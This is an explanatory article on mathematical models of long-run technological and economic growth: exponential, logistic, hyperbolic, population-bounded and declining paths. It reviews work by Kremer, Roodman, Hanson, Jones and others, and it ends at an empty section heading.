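# S-curve, linear, population-bounded, hyperbolic or declining: possible paths of technological progress in the age of AI

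## Five possible curves and the growth law behind them

Technological progress is the growth over time of what people are able to make and do. It has raised living standards in rich countries for a century and a half, at a pace steady enough that many forecasts assume it will continue. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have reopened the question of where progress is heading, because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces new technology, including research on building better AI. Economists, computer scientists and futurists have proposed very different curves for the path ahead, and five of them recur.

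On an S-curve, progress is nearly exponential at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Linear progress adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists. When progress is population-bounded, the number and ability of human researchers set its long-run pace. Hyperbolic progress speeds up so sharply that its equation gives an infinite value at a definite date. Decline means that people have less usable technology over time, and a long decline is a dark age. Exponential growth, which adds the same percentage every year, is the baseline for comparing all five.

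### The growth law

A single short equation produces most of these curves:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology on some scale, dA/dt is the amount added per year, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed of progress depends on the current level. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that economists typically use this form because one adjustable number covers so many kinds of growth. Ord writes the exponent as r, and Anders Sandberg writes it as φ in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

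When p = 0, the right-hand side is k, so earlier inventions neither help nor hinder later ones and A rises in a straight line. When p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level, so A grows exponentially at the constant rate k. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear and slower than exponential. At p = ½, for instance, A grows with the square of time. Ord lists p = 0.999 as growing with roughly the thousandth power of time, which every exponential eventually overtakes. If p is negative, each advance makes the next one slower, but progress never stops completely.

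When p is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With 3% initial growth, this takes 33.3 years if p = 2 and 333 years if p = 1.1. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite in this way, and Sandberg compares such singularities to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which only mark where the theories stop applying. A hyperbola can still describe the years before the singularity well. Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without reaching infinity in finite time, but this requires an equation other than the simple power law.

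An S-curve needs one more term. Subtract a crowding effect from exponential growth and the result is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on A. When A is 1% of K, crowding removes 1% of the growth, too little to notice. At half of K it removes half, and at K it removes all. Sandberg gives one reason why knowledge might behave like this. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, the remaining ones become harder to find as more become known.

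Technology declines when losses (skills that die out, equipment that nobody can repair) exceed gains, making the right-hand side of the growth law negative. In the simplest case, dA/dt = −kA, technology shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

In population-bounded growth, the limit comes from the number of researchers, which is part of the constant k. If ideas get harder to find, p is below 1 and the growth rate falls when the number of researchers is constant, but technology can still grow exponentially if that number does. The number of researchers may also depend on A, either because better technology feeds more people or because AI systems do the research. The effective exponent is then higher than the one that describes ideas alone, and it can exceed 1.

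### Exponential growth as the reference case

Growth is exponential when p = 1. Below that value, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances, and above it the rate rises. Sandberg observes that any model in which a quantity contributes to its own growth in simple proportion will grow exponentially, and gives the example of an economy that reinvests all of its output.

The historical record is a stronger reason to start from steady exponential growth. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, put the growth of output per person in the United States at about 1.9% a year since 1870, which compounds to roughly an eighteenfold rise by 2024. The rate held through two world wars and the Great Depression, and the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer did not permanently change it.

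In theory, though, exponential growth is an odd thing to expect. Economists call it a knife-edge case because p must equal exactly 1, and even a slight deviation eventually produces a different kind of curve. In a 2007 paper that Sandberg discusses, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen defended the exponential on theoretical grounds. They argued that a plausible history of knowledge should neither start from zero at a definite date in the past nor reach infinity at a definite date in the future. Exponents below 1 violate the first requirement and exponents above 1 violate the second, which leaves only the exponential. Sandberg replies that a growth model doesn't need to hold for all time, as long as it fits the last two centuries and the next few decades. This seems right, and it means that the exponential is the reference case because of data such as the American series rather than any general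 principle.

### A worked comparison

Four of the curves can start with A equal to 1 and growing by 3% a year. For the logistic path with a ceiling of 4, k has to be 0.04, because crowding already removes a quarter of the growth when A is 1.

| Path | Equation | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Growth rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | dA/dt = 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.6% |
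| Logistic, ceiling 4 | dA/dt = 0.04A − 0.01A² | 1.33 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 1.9% |
| Exponential (p = 1) | dA/dt = 0.03A | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 3.0% |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | dA/dt = 0.03A² | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.0 | 30% |

After ten years, the linear and exponential paths differ by less than 4%, and the logistic and exponential paths by less than 2%. An error of that size in the data could hide the difference. Yet the logistic path eventually levels off at 4, while the exponential path passes 20 by the end of the century.

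The logistic path is especially deceptive because an observer who looks at absolute gains sees them grow each year until the midpoint in year 27. The straight line, which looks like the slowest of the four, overtakes the logistic path around year 90.

The hyperbola pulls away from the exponential early in this example. Its first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 4.2. A reaches 10 in year 30, 100 in year 33, and infinity four months later. But the curves separate this early because p = 2. With p = 1.1 and the same start, A is 1.36 after ten years and 2.57 after thirty, against 1.35 and 2.46 for the exponential. Both hyperbolas end in a singularity, but with p = 1.1, three decades of good data would barely distinguish the curve from an exponential.

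Only decline can be recognized at once, because A falls. A loss of 3% a year reduces A to 0.74 after ten years and 0.41 after thirty. Even then, a temporary slump and the start of a dark age look alike for some time. Statistical tests can distinguish the curves given a long enough series, but in the early years the choice between them has to rest mostly on an argument about what drives progress and what might obstruct it.

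### What A can stand for

The law applies to any quantity that grows, and authors have used A to represent very different things. Some use the world's population, as Heinz von Foerster and colleagues did in 1960. Others use gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Growth economists usually use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as a proxy for technology. In recent work on AI, A is often the efficiency of software, meaning how much an AI system gets done with a given amount of computing power, or the capability of AI systems as measured by a benchmark.

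These quantities need not move together. AI capability could climb steeply while gross world product keeps to its old trend, because factories, laws and habits take time to change. The distinction also matters within AI, where Ord points out that models using software efficiency as A describe an "efficiency explosion", meaning rapid growth in the amount of AI labour, but do not establish whether any single system becomes more intelligent.

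The shape of the curve can depend on what one counts. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of cumulative investment. If investment grows exponentially, that total grows only linearly. Second-rate findings, however, may grow in proportion to investment, in which case their total would grow exponentially.

There is a similar gap between what goes into research and what comes out. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Since 1990, the computing power used in these fields has grown by between 38% and 145% a year, and it accounts for half or more of all their improvement. Each added unit of computing power has only a tiny effect, but the number of units has grown so fast that progress has still been substantial.

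Even when people agree on what to measure, they still have to choose a scale. Ord shows this with chess. Measured by Elo rating, chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the standard scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Leaving draws aside, a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year has odds of winning of ten to one after 8 years, a hundred to one after 16 and a thousand to one after 24. Its rating rises linearly, while its odds grow exponentially, by about 33% a year. The share of games it wins goes from 50% at the start to 91%, 99% and 99.9% in those same years, which is the upper half of an S-curve.

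Ord sees no obvious way to settle which description of chess progress is best, and the same problem applies to AI as a whole. Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system solves. This score cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

Some features of a curve stay the same when the scale changes. If one counts A² in place of A, the exponent changes but stays on the same side of 1. Taking logarithms changes the curve more, turning an exponential into a straight line, but it cannot remove a singularity. The hyperbola in the worked example reaches infinity after 33.3 years whether one plots A or its logarithm. Ord concludes that the choice between a measure and its logarithm greatly affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but hardly affects whether it ends in a singularity.

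A measure can reach infinity at a finite date without anything impossible happening if the same property has an upper limit on another scale. Ord gives the example of a machine whose average time between failures rises to infinity at some date. Its reliability reaches 100% on that date, which is unusual but possible. The time horizon, a popular measure of AI capability, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but a system could achieve that and still lack other abilities, such as learning on the job.

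### Earlier lists of paths

Well before the current wave of AI, Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, drew possible futures of technology as lines on a graph of technological development against time. He sorted them into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and a gradual or abrupt rise to a "posthuman" condition. He preferred "development" to "progress" because a higher point on the graph is not necessarily better.

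A list with five degrees of change appeared on the Strategic Philosophy blog on 21 June 2009, under the title *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009). Its author is Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement; 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) credits More with the same scheme. More thought that Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of a technological singularity had narrowed the debate to people for and against that one scenario, and wanted a wider choice. The five degrees are:

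- regression, in which civilisation gives up or loses technology it once had;
- a stationary state, in which existing technology stays in use and nothing new arrives;
- linear progress, which More also called the "Boring Future" and took to be what most people expect;
- constrained exponential progress, or a "Surge";
- super-exponential progress, the Singularity.

Each curve can emerge from many separate choices or be imposed by a central authority, which makes ten scenarios. Regression, for example, might follow from cultural exhaustion or from a global theocracy. More classed the European Dark Ages as a stationary state in which compulsion held technology at a fixed level.

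More's favourite was the Surge. In remarks that 33rd Square quotes, More objects that the Singularity requires all technologies to take off together at the same pace, and expects "maybe a series of surges", each of which tails off. In terms of the growth law, this is a series of S-curves. The stationary state is an S-curve that has already reached its ceiling. More's list does not include population-bounded growth, which comes from growth economics.

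In a survey published in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which More co-edited, Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity". They include accelerating change, an intelligence explosion in which smarter systems build still smarter ones, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the midpoint of a giant S-curve, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. He also lists literally infinite progress, but remarks that few if any people find it plausible. He then reviews the equations behind these ideas and finds that even slightly increasing returns (p a little above 1) tend to produce radical growth.

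Sandberg is more guarded about the evidence. Attempts to fit curves to lists of historical turning points have little data to work with and are biased towards recent events, which people remember better. One such formula, which converges in 2053, was based on five data points. Theodore Modis collected turning points from the history of the universe and found that an S-curve fitted best, with the present near the halfway mark. Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade.

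Recent lists are narrower and more cautious. Wynne and Derr, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plot four paths for American output per person up to 2050: the old trend, a small boost from AI, a benign singularity and human extinction. They see little evidence for giving either extreme much weight. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI, with scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off. Both of these AI reports use the present trend as the middle case, and neither includes a path on which AI capability falls.

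## The historical case for hyperbolic growth

The argument that human history follows a hyperbola started with population figures. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They had searched the literature for estimates and thrown out those that seemed only to copy one another. Their curve was

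N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. It misses the data by about 7% on average. The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero late in 2026, at which point N becomes infinite, and the paper's full title named the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. Since the margin of error was five and a half years either way, the exact day was a joke.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers follow the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues based their curve on a different assumption. They argued that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. Each new member makes the coalition more capable, so the growth rate rises with the population. When they estimated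 the strength of this effect from the data, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to N, which means p in the growth law is about 2.

On such a curve, the population doubles each time half the years remaining before the singularity pass. The date of the singularity can also be predicted more precisely as it approaches. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

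The table compares the equation with official estimates of the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

For more than thirty years the forecast was, if anything, too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date, the world's population was still above the equation's prediction. By 2000 the prediction was about an eighth too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the real figure. Birth rates had fallen even as people grew richer. These errors refute the equation as a forecast, but they don't explain why it fitted the previous two thousand years so well.

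### More people, more ideas

An economic explanation came three decades later. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, begins with the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. Ten million people include ten times as many potential inventors as one million, and everyone can use what any of them discovers. Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. Technology A then grows at a rate proportional to population N:

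(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g measures how inventive each person is.

Better technology also increases population, because it produces more food. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and income per head falls as population grows. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles at the number of people the land can feed with existing technology. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

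Putting the two halves together closes the loop. More people have more ideas, the ideas allow the land to feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. Writing s for land's share of output, the result is

(dN/dt)/N = (g/s)N

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is again the growth law with p = 2.

The assumption that each invention adds a fixed percentage to technology is strong. Kremer also considers the case where each invention adds only a fixed amount, so that a constant population would produce linear progress. When population grows with the food supply, its growth rate still rises with N to the power of about two-thirds, so p is about 1.67 and the path is still a hyperbola.

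To test the model, Kremer assembled estimates of the world's population going back a million years, from 125,000 in 1,000,000 BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 5.33 billion in 1990. Annual growth rose from less than 0.001% before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and the year 1, 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line gives growth of about zero at a population of zero, as the model requires. When Kremer estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values from 1.9 to 2.4.

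Kremer's full model also allows for the slowdown in population growth after 1970. Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster and income per head starts to rise. Richer parents have fewer children, so new technology adds less to population growth. In this model, the hyperbola describes only the long period before that change, so it doesn't imply that population would ever become infinite.

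### Five regions cut off by the sea

A correlation between population and its growth over time could have other causes, such as an outside influence that made technology advance faster and faster whatever the number of people. Kremer therefore looked for places that had started with similar technology and then lost contact. At the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have had the most advanced technology when Columbus restored contact.

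| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farms and calendars. Hunter-gatherers in mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

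The model explains the order of the regions better than their actual densities. Kremer chose the strength of the feedback so that the model matched the Old World's density in 1500. The model then came close for Australia and was roughly right for Tasmania, but it gave the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density. The required feedback was also about six times as strong as in the million-year data. And with only five regions, anything else that increases with land area, such as the variety of plants and animals available to farmers, could produce the same order. Still, this part of the case depends least on guesses about ancient growth rates, since it relies on what Europeans found around 1500 and later.

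### World output and the year 2047

Population stopped being a good stand-in for human capability once people began to turn higher output into higher incomes instead of larger families. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) therefore studies gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early output figures are mostly population figures multiplied by a constant.

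A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 fits this series of world output very well, while exponential growth fits it badly. On a suitable scale the hyperbola becomes a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from it. If the line is extended, world output passes $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level.

Roodman explains the acceleration with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that within a generation people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Output quadruples, because the economy has twice the labour, capital and skills, and better technology makes them twice as productive. The larger output allows more reinvestment, so in the next generation every input triples and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. This doesn't happen in textbook growth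 models, because technology in them improves at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. If part of output goes into improving technology, explosive growth is the usual result.

Earlier work had fitted smooth curves, which leave out the centuries-long effects of plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman's main model adds a random shock at every moment, which changes the level of output and therefore all later growth. In simulations starting in 10,000 BC, output explodes by 3000 BC in one run and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in some others. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs.

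The explosion is almost certain in Roodman's model, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 10⁶⁹. These odds account for random events and imprecision in the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that growth follows a different equation.

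Roodman tested his hyperbolic growth model by refitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its forecast for the next date with what happened. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and the results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Three such high values in a row would be very unlikely if the model were right. Since 1990, four results in a row have been low, and growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the model implies. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) suggests that a model with several interacting variables might better reproduce both the early run of high results and the recent run of low ones.

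Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. In his view, such an economy could boom, collapse (as in a variant of the model with natural resources) or do some of both.

### How far to trust the forecast

Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the extrapolation in detail and trusted its date much less than its general message. The model's median forecast for growth in 2020, made with data up to 2019, was 7%. World output had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and the richest economies by about 2%. The forecast is so high because the equation calculates growth from the level of output and does not directly use its recent growth rate.

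An error of that size matters a great deal on a hyperbola. The growth rate has to double about 1.8 times to get from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%, so a model that starts at 7% skips the slower half of the doublings. Roodman's equation gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth. When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5%, that date moved to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to 2110 or later. He doesn't regard the adjusted versions as better models, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. But the forecast is a poor guide to timing, because changing the starting growth rate by a few percentage points moves the date by several decades.

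Davidson also objects that the theory behind the equation depends on more output leading to more people, who have more ideas. Higher output stopped leading to more people in the richest countries around 1880, when families became smaller as incomes rose. Until something restores this link, there is little reason to expect the old acceleration to resume, and we cannot tell from the historical data when that will happen.

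Davidson still gives some weight to the long-run record. The resulting Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, includes an argument from ignorance. People may distrust every specific theory of why growth sped up over millennia and then held steady after 1900, but they still know that the growth rate has risen greatly in the past. That is a reason to give some probability to another rise.

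### Smooth curve or separate jumps

All these fits depend on estimates of population in the distant past. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes them jokingly admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. After also examining archaeological series based on radiocarbon dates, Garfinkel concluded that the best-grounded data are, if anything, slightly at odds with a hyperbola. Fitting Kremer's population series only up to 1700 gave a range for p of about 0.8 to 1.5, which includes plain exponential growth (p = 1).

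Everyone in this debate accepts that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that a one-off transition, from farming societies with one typical growth rate to industrial societies with a higher one, explains the rise at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend. Farming societies got almost all their energy from plants and animals, could move goods only as fast as wind or animals could carry them, and did hardly any organised research. Several of these limits disappeared within a few centuries. Much of the earlier growth in farming societies also came from clearing land and spreading known crops, which Kremer's model treats as the result of invention.

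Kremer had anticipated part of the complaint about data. Random errors in the estimates would weaken the correlation between population and growth, because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too high. And McEvedy and Jones thought population surged after great inventions and then levelled off, so any bias in their guesses should work against a smooth hyperbola. These are fair defences against the charge that bad data created the pattern. But they don't make up for the missing information, and Garfinkel's reading remains possible because the pattern rests mostly on a few reliable recent centuries.

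In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. The apparent acceleration between antiquity and the Middle Ages could vanish if the estimate for the year 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5. He thought that losing this data point left the overall case much the same, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better. A model with several separate eras also needs more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two eras would also produce an acceleration lasting a few centuries.

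Roodman added in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether p equals 2, while a singularity requires only that p exceed 1. Roodman's own estimate for world output is about 1.55. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes values both above and below 1. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which weighs the exchange, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. That seems right for the whole period, although the ambiguity deserves more emphasis for the millennia before 1500.

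The idea of separate jumps has a mathematical form of its own. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years as a series of exponential eras. Each new era starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest. In a version with four exponentials added together, the main eras are these:

| Era | Doubling time of output | Largest part of the economy from |
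|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson's sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. However, the sum has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three, which partly explains the better fit. One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson concludes that it mainly smooths the transition from farming to industry, and the fit is visibly much worse without it.

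Hanson prefers a second version with three eras and an adjustable speed of transition between them. In it, the change from hunting to farming is abrupt, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry is gradual, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms. Industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years in this version and should have become the larger part of the economy around 2020. Recent growth does not support that estimate, since by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

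If growth has jumped from one era to the next before, it could jump again. In Hanson's preferred model, each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and if the next transition were similar, output would double every one to three weeks. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper puts the new doubling time in days and says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century. Two or three past transitions are very few from which to predict another. But anyone who rejects the hyperbola in favour of separate eras still has to explain why the industrial era should be the last.

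### A hyperbola that began around 1700

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) combines elements of both views. It applies a simple graphical test to population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. If population follows a hyperbola with p = 2, one divided by population falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity.

The long record doesn't form one straight line. From 10,000 to 3000 BC population grew roughly exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then became faster than exponential, following an equation that resembles the logistic one with the crowding effect turned into a bonus:

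dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As the population increases, the second term becomes dominant and the curve approaches a hyperbola, here with a singularity in the year 3130. If growth had stayed on that curve, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

Around 1700 the number of people added each year rose to roughly four times what the earlier path implied, and population moved onto a much steeper hyperbola. Fitted to the data from 1700 to 2000, this hyperbola reaches a singularity in 2030, close to the date that von Foerster and colleagues had calculated from data covering a longer period. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people from 1700 to 2000.

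A break around 1700 fits Garfinkel's account of a transition and the nineteenth-century results that were too high for Roodman's model to explain. But growth was faster than exponential both before and after the break. The evidence for the earlier acceleration relies on uncertain ancient estimates like those Kremer used, so the hyperbola after 1700, which covers three centuries and has already ended, is better supported.

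Since 2000 the plotted line has curved away from zero. Yakovenko fits this bend with a formula in which population approaches the singularity but then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The slowdown in population growth appears in the data, but the predicted decline comes from the formula, which is symmetrical about 2030 and so makes population fall as fast as it rose. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by nearly 1% a year, fast enough to exceed the predicted peak in little more than two years. For it to fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year from 2030, far more than falling birth rates alone could plausibly cause.

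## Growth limited by the number and ability of people

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed the 1960s peak in population growth in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). The essay plots how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. On logarithmic scales, the doubling times decline along a nearly straight line that points to infinite output in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 they stop falling, and the economy then grows at a roughly steady percentage rate.

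Alexander argues that the loop in Kremer's model broke when higher incomes stopped leading parents to have more children, so extra income no longer produced extra inventors. Machines such as tractors made up for some of the missing workers, but not for the missing inventors. A rich country can still send a larger share of its people to university and into research, but that share can't grow forever.

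The date of the change is less certain than the explanation for it. Alexander's graph plots time as years before 2020. When one reader used 2050 and 2100 instead, the latest points moved closer together and a straight line nearly fitted them all. A version that plots doubling times against the size of the economy doesn't depend on a reference year, and it shows the same bend. The change also came at different times in different places, and Alexander puts it at about 1900 for Britain.

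Without the old feedback loop, the available researchers limit how fast technology can advance. That limit depends on whether research gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

### Jones's growth law

In a well-known 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage for ever, and twice as many researchers make it grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrial countries contradicts this. Their research effort had risen enormously, while their growth rates had not. Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, proposed a modified equation:

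dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new technology. If some researchers duplicate others' work, λ is lower, and at λ = 0.75 the same doubling raises the flow by only 68%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and β = 0 gives Romer's model.

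With a constant number of researchers, this is the growth law with p = 1 − β. Any β above zero makes p less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. To see what happens when the number of researchers grows, divide both sides by A to get the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δL^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows by n a year, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run result:

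g = λn/β

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the research population grows, not on its size. If a government doubles its research staff once, technology advances faster for a while and reaches a permanently higher level, but the growth rate gradually returns to where it was. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. With λ = 1 and β = 3, r is 1/3, so a research population that grows by 1% a year sustains technological growth of a third of a percent a year.

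If the research staff instead stays the same size, β is 3 and technology starts out growing at 2% a year, then the solution is A = (1 + 0.06t)^(1/3), where t is the number of years and A starts at 1.

| Year | Technology with constant staff | Growth rate with constant staff | Technology if growth stayed at 2% | Staff needed to keep growth at 2% (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 1 |
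| 50 | 1.59 | 0.5% | 2.72 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 0.29% | 7.39 | 403 |
| 200 | 2.35 | 0.15% | 54.6 | about 163,000 |

After 50 years, technology is 59% above its starting level, and growth has fallen from 2% a year to 0.5%. Technology first doubles after 117 years, compared with 35 years under steady 2% growth. Progress never stops, but keeping growth at 2% would require 20 times the original number of researchers after 50 years, and soon after that more people than the world could supply.

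### How fast ideas get harder to find

The example depends heavily on β. The best-known attempt to measure β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. It counts those people by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers. A less able researcher earns less and therefore counts for less, so the measure covers ability as well as numbers.

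The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. Sustaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The multiple is 8 under a narrow count of semiconductor research and about 350 when counting only the chip makers Intel and AMD, but every version shows a large rise.

Farm research shows a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better corn seed rose 23-fold while the growth of corn yields slowed, so each researcher's contribution to growth fell by a factor of 52. When research on pests and weeds is included, effort rose about fivefold and research productivity fell by a factor of 12. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved every 13 years, so research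 effort had to double in that time to keep growth steady.

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives β. These estimates come from the 2017 working paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*:

| Technology | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
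| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Wheat, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |

Cotton is an exception, since its research productivity rose when crop protection is counted. Research productivity in chips fell faster than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β. Each 1% improvement in chips made the next one only about 0.2% harder to achieve, compared with 3.4% economy-wide. Productivity still fell faster because chips improved so much. Strong demand for computing paid for more and more researchers, and their number, rather than any unusual difficulty, pushed productivity down. A growing research population can support very fast progress in one field and slow progress in another.

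### Objections to the measurements

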